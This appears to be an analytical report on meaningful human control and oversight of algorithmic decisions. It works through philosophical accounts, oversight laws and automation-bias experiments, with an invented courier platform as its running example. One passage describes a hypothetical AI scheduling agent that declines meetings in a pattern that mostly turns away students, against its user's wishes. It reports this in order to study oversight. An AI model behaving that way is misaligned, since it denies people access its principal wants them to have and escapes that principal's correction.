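- Action: a human operator must do something to start the attack.
- Accountability: those who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome.

A person's presence guarantees none of these except perhaps the action. Someone can cause an attack without contributing any judgement to it. In a later paper, Article 36 (2016) gave the example of a person who presses a "fire" button in response to a computer's signals, without any real awareness of the situation.

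The phrase soon spread without the reference to individual attacks. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, pointed out that the phrase could mean control over a weapon system, its critical functions or each attack. Similarly, a manager on the invented courier platform controls the cut-off, but nobody controls the 500 individual demotions.

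A person's mere presence is still offered as reassurance about civilian systems. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) applies its title to descriptions that mention a "human in the loop" to make a system look safe without explaining what the person does.

### The source in Fischer and Ravizza's theory

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) give the most influential philosophical account of human control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They explain why a human's presence is too weak a standard. A person may be able to influence one part of a process but not the parts that matter more morally, or may lack the information or options to do anything useful. Even someone whose actions make a difference may misunderstand what the system can do.

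Their account adapts a theory of moral responsibility that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. The theory is compatibilist, meaning it holds that people can be responsible for their actions even if those actions have ordinary causes. Fischer and Ravizza argue that people are responsible when they have "guidance control", which has two conditions.

The process that leads to the person's action must respond to reasons in a wide enough range of circumstances. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see a strong reason to help a stranger in the street and still be unable to leave the house, because the phobia prevents that reason from affecting what they do.

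The process must also be the person's own. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but someone else put that process in place. By contrast, a person who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin has accepted that way of deciding and remains responsible for the outcome.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an automated system as part of the process through which people decide and act. Responsiveness to reasons then becomes the tracking condition, and ownership becomes the tracing condition. Meaningful human control requires both, but neither requires a person to approve every output, so 500 automatic demotions could in principle be under human control. The theory therefore differs from Article 36's demand for human action in each attack.

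### Tracking

The tracking condition requires a decision-making system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. This applies no matter how many devices or pieces of software separate people from the effects of its decisions.

Software does not have to understand a reason to track it. Its behaviour only has to change when the reason changes, as the mercury in a thermometer rises and falls with the temperature. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take this idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which considers what would happen in other situations. Suppose a method M is meant to detect a fact P. M tracks P if:

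- M would indicate P if P were true;
- M would not indicate P if P were false.

A system can produce good results without meeting these conditions. One image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

A controlled system has to track both facts and human reasons. A weapon that can't detect children near a target fails to track the facts, even if its commander wants to spare them. If it detects the children and attacks anyway, it fails to track the commander's reasons for sparing them. The system doesn't have to be infallible, but people have to decide how reliable it must be for its purpose.

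The table shows how to test for tracking. It starts with the honest courier with the old phone and a fraud score of 64, and changes one thing about her situation at a time.

| Change | Should her priority change? | Does it change? |
|---|---|---|
| She moves to a district of low buildings and her signal gaps stop | No, she is honest in both places | Yes, her score falls below 60 |
| She proves that her phone causes the gaps | Yes, she should regain her priority | No, the rule uses only the score |
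| She starts to fake her location without interrupting the signal | Yes, she is now committing fraud | No, the score depends only on gaps |
| Managers decide that 60 is too strict and raise the cut-off to 70 | Yes, if the managers' reasons count | Yes, she regains her priority |

The platform fails the test in the first three cases because it responds to signal gaps much as the classifier responded to snow. It passes in the last case because managers can change a number to change who loses priority.

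The company might be satisfied with this. Suppose 400 of the 500 demoted couriers are honest, and each of the 100 dishonest ones would otherwise cost the company £50 a week. Suppose also that other couriers take over the honest couriers' deliveries at no extra cost. The rule then saves the company £5,000 a week, a figure that leaves out the honest couriers' lost income. Demotion tracks the company's aim of reducing fraud but not the courier's good reason for her signal gaps.

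### Tracing

Tracing is an older idea about responsibility over time. A drunk driver may be incapable of controlling the car at the moment of a crash, but is still responsible because they chose to drink when they knew they would drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this from one person's earlier choices to systems with many people and devices. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, both of these things:

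- the system's capabilities and its possible effects on the world;
- that others may have legitimate moral reactions to them, such as blame, because of those effects and their own role.

The same person must meet both requirements of the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but think the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Neither group meets the condition, even though nobody intends to misuse the weapon.

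The courier platform could fail in the same way. The supplier's engineers know that their score produces many false alarms but consider the platform responsible for how it uses the score. The platform's manager expects couriers to blame him for unfair demotions, but he believes that a score of 64 usually means fraud. If the engineers told him the rate of false alarms, he could satisfy both requirements.

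This does not require one person to understand every line of code. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), which adapts the theory to scientific research, notes that the original account suits systems with many people and requires only some of them to meet the conditions. A pilot, for example, relies on engineers and inspectors. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that users must check whether a system lets them do what they ought to do, and that designers must not make such checks unreasonably difficult. The platform's manager would not need the supplier's formula if he knew how often honest couriers score 60 or more, and why.

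The phrase "in a position to understand" creates a loophole. A platform might claim that its manager meets the condition because he could have asked the supplier. The discussion of military commanders suggests a stricter reading. In that discussion, an official duty to assess a weapon does not show that a commander can do so in practice. Commanders also need suitable training and a real sense that they are responsible for the weapon's actions.

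### Immediate and distant reasons

A system may respond to some of a person's reasons and not to others. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, study this in cars that either a person or software can drive. They distinguish reasons by how far they are from an action in time and how general they are. An immediate, or "proximal", reason might be the intention to brake now. A distant, or "distal", reason might be the driver's plan to get home safely.

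The car may handle every manoeuvre well and still fail to follow the driver's plan, for example by prioritising speed when the driver would prefer safety. Distant reasons can also come from people outside the car. A white paper from the Norwegian research organisation SINTEF places legislation among the distant influences on an automated vehicle. A setting that keeps the vehicle farther from others is a closer influence on its movements.

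The distinction is useful for job allocation, where small decisions add up. On the invented platform, each job the demoted courier misses goes to someone with a higher rank, and that difference in rank is an adequate immediate reason. But over time, her accepted jobs fall from 45 a week to 12. If the managers also want to treat honest couriers fairly, the system is failing to track that distant reason. They would not notice this from any single job offer, so they would have to look at what happens to couriers over several weeks.

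### From the theory to properties of a system

Tracking and tracing are not specific enough for an engineer to build from. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) therefore proposed four properties that designers can work towards. The list came from discussion among engineers, computer scientists, philosophers and designers, not from experiments. The table applies these properties to the invented platform.

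| Property | Possible application |
|---|---|
| The system has an explicit domain of morally acceptable use and stays within it | The platform uses the score only to select cases for investigation |
| People and software have appropriate and compatible representations | The supplier and the platform agree on what a score of 64 means |
| A person's responsibility matches their ability and authority to control the system | The manager who set the cut-off answers for the demotions, and the reviewer does not |
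| Explicit links connect the software's actions to people who are aware of their moral responsibility | The record of each demotion names the manager who approved the rule |

The first property extends an idea from car design. An automated car has an "operational design domain", the conditions, such as road types and weather, in which its automation is supposed to work. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add a moral domain, because a system may be able to do something it should not do, just as a hammer can be used to injure someone.

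They also describe a hypothetical hiring system in which software scores recorded video interviews by analysing facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice. Its developers trained it on interviews with the employer's current staff and their annual performance evaluations. The employer sets a pass mark, and the software compiles a list of candidates for the next round. Neither the candidates nor the employer receives an explanation of the scores.

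The employer in this example wants a more diverse workforce. But if the current staff are similar to one another, the software may give higher scores to candidates who resemble them, and the employer's reason would then have little influence on the scores. The employer can move the pass mark, but this does not change which traits the software scores highly. In this respect the employer resembles a commander who sets the parameters of a mission without understanding how the weapon selects its targets.

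### The objection that the theory does not say whose reasons count

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that their definition requires a system to track human reasons but does not specify whose. The reasons could be those of an operator, a designer or a legislator. They also accept that a system under meaningful human control may pursue bad goals. In their example, a commander uses a weapon for an unlawful attack, knowing that it can't comply with the laws of war. The weapon does what she wants, and she understands both its limits and her own responsibility, so both conditions hold.

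A platform could reach the same position. Suppose the manager learns that 400 of the 500 demoted couriers are honest. He accepts that people may blame him, but keeps the rule because it saves £5,000 a week. If only his reasons count, the platform now satisfies both tracking and tracing. The system has come under control because he learned about the wrongful demotions, although no courier is better off.

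Defenders of the theory can reply that control and justice are separate. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider meaningful human control necessary for a system to be morally good, but not sufficient. Such control still has some value in the bad cases, because the commander is clearly culpable and the manager can't claim that the software made the choice. This reply is consistent, but it means a courier can't conclude that a platform treats her fairly just because it claims to have meaningful human control.

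Another reply relies on the word "relevant". *Human-controllable AI* (2025) repeats the original account's point that tracking is not morally neutral. Someone has to judge which reasons are relevant before anyone can test whether the system responds to them. Under the original account, an automated car would have to obey all traffic rules set by public authorities, whatever its driver prefers. Similarly, the EU's Platform Work Directive could make some of a courier's interests relevant even if her platform's managers did not care about them.

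This second reply is hard to reconcile with the example of the commander. The laws of war seem clearly relevant to an attack, so a weapon that can't follow them should fail the tracking condition. If the relevant reasons are those of the people in charge, a controlled system can be thoroughly unjust. But if they are the reasons that ought to count, people must settle a moral disagreement before they can say whether the system is under control.

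Veluwenkamp (2022) addresses this ambiguity in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*. Philosophers distinguish motivating reasons, the considerations a person acts on, from normative reasons, which count for or against an action whether or not anyone acts on them. Veluwenkamp argues that a system under meaningful human control must track normative reasons. By this standard, tracking the manager's wish to save £5,000 would not be enough.

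But Veluwenkamp also points out that this creates a new difficulty. On some moral theories, normative reasons are the same for everyone. If an honest courier's loss of income gives anyone who could prevent it a reason to do so, a system that responds to this reason does not track any particular person's reasons. Tracking was partly meant to identify who is responsible for the system, and it would then fail to do so.

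In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) answer that the relevant reasons depend on people's roles. For example, a supervisor has reasons to make time for her own students that a stranger lacks. Even if this duty ultimately rests on reasons that everyone shares, it becomes hers through her position. Baum and colleagues accept that this limits the theory to cases where someone has such a role.

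Roles help identify who should have cared about the couriers, and people can't redefine the duties of a role entirely as they like. Roles are less helpful when duties conflict. The platform's manager has duties to his employer and perhaps to the couriers, and people may disagree about how much he owes a self-employed courier. Baum and colleagues expect such disagreements and argue that others must be able to challenge how someone in his position resolves them.

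### Recent work on office tasks and public administration

Baum and colleagues apply the theory to a hypothetical AI agent that answers routine messages, schedules meetings and declines requests for the leader of a research group. Over a week, the agent has a good reason for each meeting it declines, such as a full calendar. But students tend to ask at short notice, so most of the refusals affect them. The leader considers mentoring important and would object if she saw the pattern, but she could not have found it in any single refusal.

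Approving every message would defeat the purpose of the agent, and a later review of the pattern might come too late. Baum and colleagues propose that the leader set out her distant reasons in advance, in what they call a normative agenda. She then inspects the agent's record and revises the agenda where it has gone wrong. An agenda has four kinds of content, which could look like this on the courier platform:

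- Purposes: reduce fraud and deliver orders on time.
- Limits on authority: the software may not lower a courier's priority because of signal gaps alone.
- Considerations: an honest courier's loss of income counts against a demotion.
- Conditions for involving a person: someone investigates if a courier's offers fall by more than 25% in a month, or if many demoted couriers work in one district.

The last condition would bring the courier with the old phone to someone's attention, because her weekly offers fell from 50 to 30 after she first lost priority. However, the proposal is more likely to work in the office than on the platform, because the research leader wants to know if her agent is turning students away. The platform's manager has little reason to look for honest couriers among the 500 as long as demoting them costs the company nothing, and the couriers, who have the strongest interest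 in a good agenda, do not write it.

Attempts to measure meaningful human control have concentrated on driving. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines data on how people drive partially automated cars with questionnaires about how much control they feel. A similar study of the platform's managers might find that they feel fully in control, since they can move the cut-off at any time. It would have to include the couriers' circumstances to find out whether the system also responds to the couriers' reasons.

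Research on public administration suggests that tracing may be demanding as well. In a study of welfare systems, Segeren, van der Voort and Dobbe (2025) argue that technical understanding is not enough, because the effects of these systems depend on people and institutions as well as software, and political actors influence them heavily. The tracing condition likewise requires someone to understand a system's effects. An engineer who could explain every step in calculating a fraud score would not meet this condition if she did not know that a courier with a score of 64 could lose most of her work.

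## Human oversight as a reviewer's power to correct decisions

Tracking and tracing are conditions on a whole system of people and software. A rival view defines oversight as one reviewer's ability to detect a bad output and stop it. Most legal tests of human involvement take this approach. This kind of oversight is also easier to inspect, because a regulator can interview the reviewer, look at her screen and count the outputs she has changed.

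### Four conditions for an effective reviewer

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) treats "effective" and "meaningful" oversight as the same thing and says its main purpose is to reduce risk. In their account, a person who oversees a system is effective if and only if she meets four conditions. For each condition, the table gives a case in which a reviewer on the invented courier platform fails only that condition. In every case, the courier under review is innocent and has a fraud score of 83.

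| Condition | What the reviewer needs | A case that fails only this condition |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects | She rejects the deactivation, but the software closes the account anyway |
| Epistemic access | Sufficient knowledge of the situation and of what she can do about it | Her screen shows only the score, so she can't tell that the courier is innocent |
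| Self-control | The ability to choose any available action and carry it out | She sees the mistake, but after a double shift she presses "approve" out of habit |
| Fitting intentions | Intentions that suit her role | She sees the mistake but approves the closure because she earns a bonus for each closed account |

Sterz and colleagues call a malfunctioning stop button a pseudo-option, because pressing it changes nothing. Organisations can create pseudo-options even when their equipment works. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades in England, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the EDPS points out that the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

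A reviewer can have epistemic access without perfect knowledge. She need not know the scoring formula as long as she knows enough to recognise and prevent a wrongful deactivation. She can also lose self-control through no fault of her own. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind would wander.

They illustrate bad intentions with a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. Fitting intentions also involve giving suitable weight to other people's interests, so a reviewer who cleared every courier out of sympathy would lack them.

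Causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together sufficient for moral responsibility, according to Sterz and colleagues, who summarise their account in a formula:

effectiveness = moral responsibility + fitting intentions.

The reviewer who wants her bonus is responsible for the wrongful deactivation, although her oversight is ineffective. The reviewer who could see only the score is not responsible, so the platform would be wrong to blame her and may itself be responsible, since it chose what to show her.

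An organisation can weaken one condition while trying to strengthen another. A duty to justify decisions may make reviewers more attentive, but if they must file a report only when they override the software, they may let errors pass to avoid filing one. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), describes something similar at Polish employment offices. Staff were told in a handbook that the system recorded every change they made, and they rarely went against the algorithm for fear of punishment.

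The conditions can also affect one another. In the experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), people without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a drone crash than people who had one. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) connects the four conditions to the design of the reviewer's job. It argues that designers can't prevent bad intentions, but that motivating and satisfying work may make good ones more likely.

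The definition leaves open how much power or knowledge is sufficient. Sterz and colleagues defend this vagueness because the answer depends on the task. Someone overseeing a factory robot may need a stop button, while an admissions committee may only need the power to disregard a recommendation. But a platform could exploit the vagueness by claiming that whatever its reviewer can see and do is enough.

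### Forming a decision and correcting one

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes gatekeepers from monitors in causal terms. A gatekeeper's involvement is constitutive because the process can't produce an effective decision without it, while a monitor's is corrective because the process produces decisions by default, which the monitor can prevent, change or override.

Baum and Laux argue that oversight is a corrective role. An overseer must be systematically prepared to monitor a system and in a position to intervene, so that she can substantially reduce its risks. Someone who must click "approve" before each decision is not an overseer if she never examines the cases.

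A reviewer who can correct decisions may protect people better than one who only has to sign them. Suppose an employee must sign every deactivation of a courier's account, and she signs 100 in an hour without reading them, 30 of them wrongful. She prevents none of the errors. Now suppose the software deactivates accounts after two days without anyone's signature, but a trained employee uses that time to compare the couriers' location records with restaurants' handover times, and stops 20 wrongful deactivations.

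Under a literal reading of Article 22 of the GDPR, the test is whether a person took part in the decision. By that standard, the careless signature counts for more than the careful monitoring. Baum and Laux consider the wording inadequate for this reason. However, the example does not show that corrective involvement is generally better. An equally careful gatekeeper would also save the 20 couriers, and her absence would not cause accounts to close.

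One person may have both roles, which creates a conflict because she is part of the process she has to check. Baum and Laux suggest adding an independent overseer at another level of the organisation. If that isn't feasible, the system could show the reviewer where her decisions differ from an independent benchmark.

Timing also limits what a correction can achieve. A manager who examines the demotions every Friday can change the cut-off for the following week, but he can't return the jobs couriers have lost since Monday. To correct a particular decision, a person must intervene before it takes effect. Some decisions happen too fast for this. Nobody can correct a car's automatic emergency braking as it happens, although someone may be able to adjust its sensitivity beforehand.

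A reviewer who works with a system for a long time may lose some of her independence from it. Baum and Laux describe an intensive care clinician whose unit's warning system has shaped her idea of a dangerous pattern. She can still override an alert, but she judges it partly by what she has learned from the system to notice. A fraud reviewer who sees only couriers with scores of 80 or more might likewise come to find every signal gap suspicious. The Dutch consultation draft suggests adding randomly chosen people whom the algorithm did not select, so that the reviewer can't assume every case deserves suspicion.

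### Legal tests for token review

Under the European guidance of 2018, the person who reviews a decision must have the authority and competence to change it and must consider all the relevant data. When the company assesses the risks of its data processing, it should also record how much people are involved and at what stage. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS recommends that deployers, as a precaution, presume the decisions are automated and oversee the system as if it operated on its own. The EDPS does not present this as an interpretation of the law.

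The Dutch authority published the final version of its guidance on 23 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). The guidance covers people, technology and design, process, and governance. The consultation draft illustrates these factors with workplace examples. In one, an algorithm flags a warehouse employee for clocking in late, and a reviewer notices that he had a dentist's appointment. In another, a manager sees that an alert about poor performance concerns the wrong employee, but nobody has shown her how to correct it, so she can't use any formal authority she may have to change the result.

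The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the national version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. The Act does not list the qualities a reviewer needs, but it lets ministers specify in regulations what counts as meaningful involvement.

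The Act also makes the distinction less important than in the EU, because UK law now generally permits solely automated decisions with significant effects unless they use sensitive data, such as health records. People affected by such decisions still have the right to receive information about them, give their views, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

California's rules on automated decision-making technology, adopted in 2025, contain a more specific test. A human reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. If the reviewer meets all three requirements, the rules do not apply to the software. Otherwise, they give people rights to notice and access and, with exceptions, the right to opt out. The rules cover significant decisions about employment and independent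 contracting, among other areas. Businesses already using such software have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

| Test | Authority | Competence | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European guidance | Can change the decision | Is competent to change it | All relevant data | Not specified |
| Dutch consultation draft | Can override the algorithm in practice, without fear of punishment | Understands the decision and, in general terms, the algorithm | All relevant factors, including ones the algorithm did not use | Enough for the decision at stake, with no fixed minimum |
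| UK Act | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| California rules | Can make or change the decision | Knows how to interpret and use the output | The output and any other relevant information | Not specified |

The European guidance and California's rules are similar on authority, competence and information, but only the Dutch draft makes time a separate consideration. Without enough time, a reviewer may be unable to use the other three. A reviewer with eight hours for 100 cases has less than five minutes for each, which may be too little to phone a restaurant and check a delivery. California's requirement to analyse other relevant information implies that a reviewer needs time to do so, but a business could dispute how much.

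An organisation may also have to prove that its reviews are real. The Dutch tax authority, the Belastingdienst, acknowledged three concerns that the country's data protection authority had raised about automated selection. One was that meaningful human intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the Belastingdienst could not yet show that it did. Uber had a similar difficulty with its review team in Kraków.

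### Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the supplier of a high-risk system, which it calls the provider, and the deployer. Under Article 14, the supplier must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively during use and prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It can build safeguards into the system or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. As appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

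- understand its capabilities and limitations and monitor it for problems;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also use the system according to the supplier's instructions, monitor it, and suspend its use if it may present a serious risk. Employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

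Neither company can meet the four conditions alone. The supplier can provide a useful explanation and a working override, but it can't stop a deployer from giving the reviewer 30 seconds per case. The deployer can hire a skilled reviewer and give her plenty of time, but she will achieve little if the supplier's software shows her only a number. The two articles also cover self-control and intentions less than knowledge and power. Awareness of automation bias may help a reviewer resist it but doesn't ensure that she will. A bonus for closing accounts could undermine her work even if she had all the training the Act requires.

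Sterz and colleagues read Article 14 as setting a minimum level of effectiveness, so a measure that can't reduce the risk is not enough. Baum and Laux also consider this a stronger standard than merely having a person present.

The Act classes AI systems as high-risk if employers or platforms use them to monitor workers' performance and behaviour, allocate tasks based on individual behaviour, or decide whether to end a working relationship. The supplier's fraud score would probably qualify if the software learned it from data. A simple rule that people wrote might not count as AI, even if it did the same harm.

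These duties do not yet apply because an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including worker management, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety legislation. Until December 2027, a courier can't rely on Articles 14 and 26, although data protection law and national laws on platform work may still help her.

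### The reviewer of the 100 flagged accounts

Suppose the invented platform gives its reviewer real power over decisions about the 100 couriers with scores of 80 or more. No account closes without her approval, and she can keep any account open without asking a manager. She has training in how the score works and how often it is wrong. She can see the location record, restaurants' handover times and customers' confirmations, and she can telephone the courier. She has 20 minutes for each case, so reviewing all 100 takes just over 33 hours, or about a working week.

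She passes the European, Dutch and Californian tests, and a court would probably find her involvement meaningful under the UK Act too. If the platform let her see only the location record, she would no longer have all the relevant data and could correct at most 10 of the 30 errors. If it let her see all the evidence but required her to finish 100 cases in two hours, she would have 72 seconds for each. She would still have her formal authority and competence, but she could hardly use them.

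Using the score to select these cases is also easier to defend than using it to demote couriers. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) advised on automated selection by Dutch tax, benefits and customs authorities. As ministers explained to the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house of the Dutch parliament, such selection needs no specific legal basis if it only helps staff decide whether to make enquiries, and if any consequences follow only after meaningful human intervention. The advice adds further conditions, such as checks for discrimination. It concerned public bodies, but a similar distinction is possible on the platform, where a score of 83 leads to an investigation and a score of 64 leads directly to a penalty.

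It is harder to tell from outside whether the reviewer does her job well. The Dutch draft recommends counting how often reviewers reject the algorithm's output, but only as a starting point for further investigation. If the reviewer cleared none of the 100 couriers, the platform would have reason to suspect a token review. But if she cleared 30, they might not be the 30 who were innocent. A reviewer who picked 30 couriers at random would on average clear nine innocent people and 21 fraudsters, and would have the same rejection rate as a perfect reviewer.

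The draft therefore also suggests planting cases with deliberately misleading data or outputs. Suppose the platform inserts ten invented couriers with high scores and clear evidence of innocence. If the reviewer clears nine of them, the platform has better evidence that she examines the cases. It still would not know how she handles less obvious errors. Constant monitoring could also make her reluctant to challenge the algorithm.

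### Where the two conceptions disagree

The reviewer's success with the 100 flagged accounts doesn't help the 500 demoted couriers, because she never sees their cases and can't restore their priority. The system still fails the tracking condition, even though she passes the legal tests.

Sterz and colleagues could reply that effectiveness depends on which risk the reviewer has to reduce. She has causal power over wrongful deactivations but none over wrongful demotions, so her oversight is ineffective if her task is to prevent honest couriers from losing work. This reply is sound, but it makes the result depend on the definition of the task. The platform can define the task as checking deactivations, and the legal tests then apply only to that review. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) acknowledges that even the Dutch guidance does not settle what counts as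 a "decision" or a substantial effect.

The conceptions can also disagree in the other direction. Suppose the platform rewrites the demotion rule to consider the courier's phone, the height of nearby buildings and the restaurants' records. An informed manager knows how often the new rule is wrong and accepts responsibility for it. The system might now satisfy tracking and tracing even though nobody reviews individual demotions. Tracking allows some errors, as long as people have decided how reliable the system must be. But if the rule wrongly demotes five couriers a week, the rival conception requires someone who can notice and reverse those mistakes, and the platform has no such person.

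A platform could combine the two approaches by assigning people to different levels of oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time overseers, who correct individual outputs, from systemic overseers, who look for patterns and can redesign the system. Compliance overseers enforce legal and contractual duties. The reviewer of the 100 accounts works in real time. A systemic overseer could notice that many demoted couriers deliver among tall buildings and change the rule instead of correcting hundreds of decisions separately.

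Having more overseers can also mean that nobody takes responsibility. Gaube and colleagues found this risk when they applied their framework to a hiring system with two formally designated overseers. On the courier platform, the reviewer might assume that the data team watches the demotions, while the data team waits for her to report complaints.

A systemic overseer whose company asks him only to reduce fraud may have the intentions his employer considers fitting and still leave the rule unchanged. The four conditions, like the tracking condition, therefore leave open whose interests count.

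## Whether reviewers correct errors, and the case for institutional oversight

Legal tests of human involvement ask whether a reviewer could correct a wrong decision. They rarely ask how often reviewers in her position do so. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that they mostly fail, and that lawmakers should stop treating a reviewer as the main protection against a bad system. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

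- People mostly can't perform the oversight that policies ask of them.
- A requirement for oversight still makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt, and it shifts blame for errors to front-line staff.
- Institutions should therefore have to justify a system, and any human oversight it relies on, before they use it.

Green surveyed 41 policy documents on government algorithms. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions (as the GDPR does), 14 state that staff must keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. He found no policy that required a system to be tested before use to see whether people could oversee it. Several of the documents also cover private organisations, so he considers much of his analysis relevant outside government.

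For the first premise, Green cites research showing that people both follow wrong advice and reject good advice. Police officers in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the actual rate. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, which led to more detention. However, child welfare staff in Allegheny County overrode many of their screening tool's errors.

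A Wisconsin case from 2016 illustrates the second premise. The state's Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular, because a score can improve sentencing only if it is allowed to change some sentences. The court relied on judicial discretion to address its concerns about the software, but that discretion did not improve the software.

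Wilson and colleagues add an example from liability law. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, which the Commission has since withdrawn, would have excluded systems in which a person played a role. This would have given companies a reason to mention a "human in the loop" even if that person did nothing useful.

### Two experiments with doctors

Medicine offers some of the clearest measurements of automation bias, because researchers can compare a doctor's answer with a known diagnosis. For *Automation Bias in Mammography*, published in May 2023, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging findings. Each image came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

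| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Someone who copied every suggestion in the second set without looking at the images would have graded 28 of the 40 correctly, or 70%. If the percentages in the table apply to that set, the very experienced radiologists scored about 71% overall, but the middle group scored about 64% and the inexperienced group about 62%, both worse than copying.

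The experiment may overstate the problem. No AI system was involved, and the run of ten correct suggestions served to establish trust, as the review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out. A wrong grade also does not necessarily mean a missed cancer. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the radiologists never read the images without suggestions, so nobody knows how many of the 12 they would have graded wrongly anyway.

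*Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2023) avoided some of these problems. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals looked for torn ligaments in 200 knee scans. Each clinician read all the scans twice, once with a real AI system and once without, with a 14-day break in between.

The clinicians' accuracy rose from 87.2% without the system to 96.4% with it. Across 8,000 assisted readings, a correct AI diagnosis led a clinician to correct an error 833 times, and a wrong one misled a clinician who had been right without it 132 times. Although those 132 cases made up 45.5% of the 290 remaining errors, the system prevented about six errors for each one it caused.

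The published breakdown also allows a more direct test of Green's first premise. The AI system was wrong in about 9% of the readings, and in two thirds of those the clinician still gave the correct diagnosis. Clinicians and software together did better than either alone.

Unlike the radiologists, these clinicians saw examples of the system's mistakes before the test, were warned not to rely on it completely, and received a confidence level with each diagnosis. The tasks also differed, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the preparation helped. Even after the warnings, the clinicians didn't notice their own bias. Wang and colleagues interviewed 20 of them, and all denied that the system had misled them. Companies should therefore give little weight to reviewers' own reports of whether they defer too much to a score.

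### The average result across many experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. They compared each combination with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Their measure, Hedges' g, is roughly

g = (average score of the combination − average score of the better one alone) / standard deviation of the scores.

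The pooled value was −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07. On a test with a standard deviation of ten points, the combination would score about two points lower on average than the better of the two alone.

A newer analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), also reports a negative value, −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18. AI agents searched for the studies, screened them and extracted the numbers with minimal human involvement, so this estimate depends on the kind of unsupervised work whose reliability is in question. The two analyses' intervals overlap, so the difference between their estimates isn't good evidence that combinations are getting worse.

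Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding standards for oversight: taking over when the software fails, detecting its errors, and "synergy", in which people and software together outperform both. The meta-analysis tests for synergy, the most demanding of the three. A reviewer can detect errors without achieving it. Suppose software decides 90 of 100 cases correctly, and a reviewer corrects four of the ten errors but overturns six of the correct decisions. Four people are spared a mistake, six others are harmed, and the number of correct decisions falls to 88.

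Vaccaro and colleagues also found that results varied around the average, with gains where people were better than the AI and losses where the AI was better. Wilson and colleagues note that the losses arose in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. A deployer that buys more accurate software may therefore get less from its reviewers unless they have information the software lacks.

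### From medicine to pay and dismissal

The doctors in both experiments had the scan in front of them, so they could check the advice against independent evidence. A platform's reviewer may see only the log that produced the score. Doctors can also learn whether they were right, since surgery shows whether a ligament is torn, but perhaps nobody will ever find out whether a courier faked her location. Without that feedback, reviewers can't easily learn when to distrust the score. The clinicians in the knee study also risked nothing by disagreeing with the software, because their answers affected no real patient.

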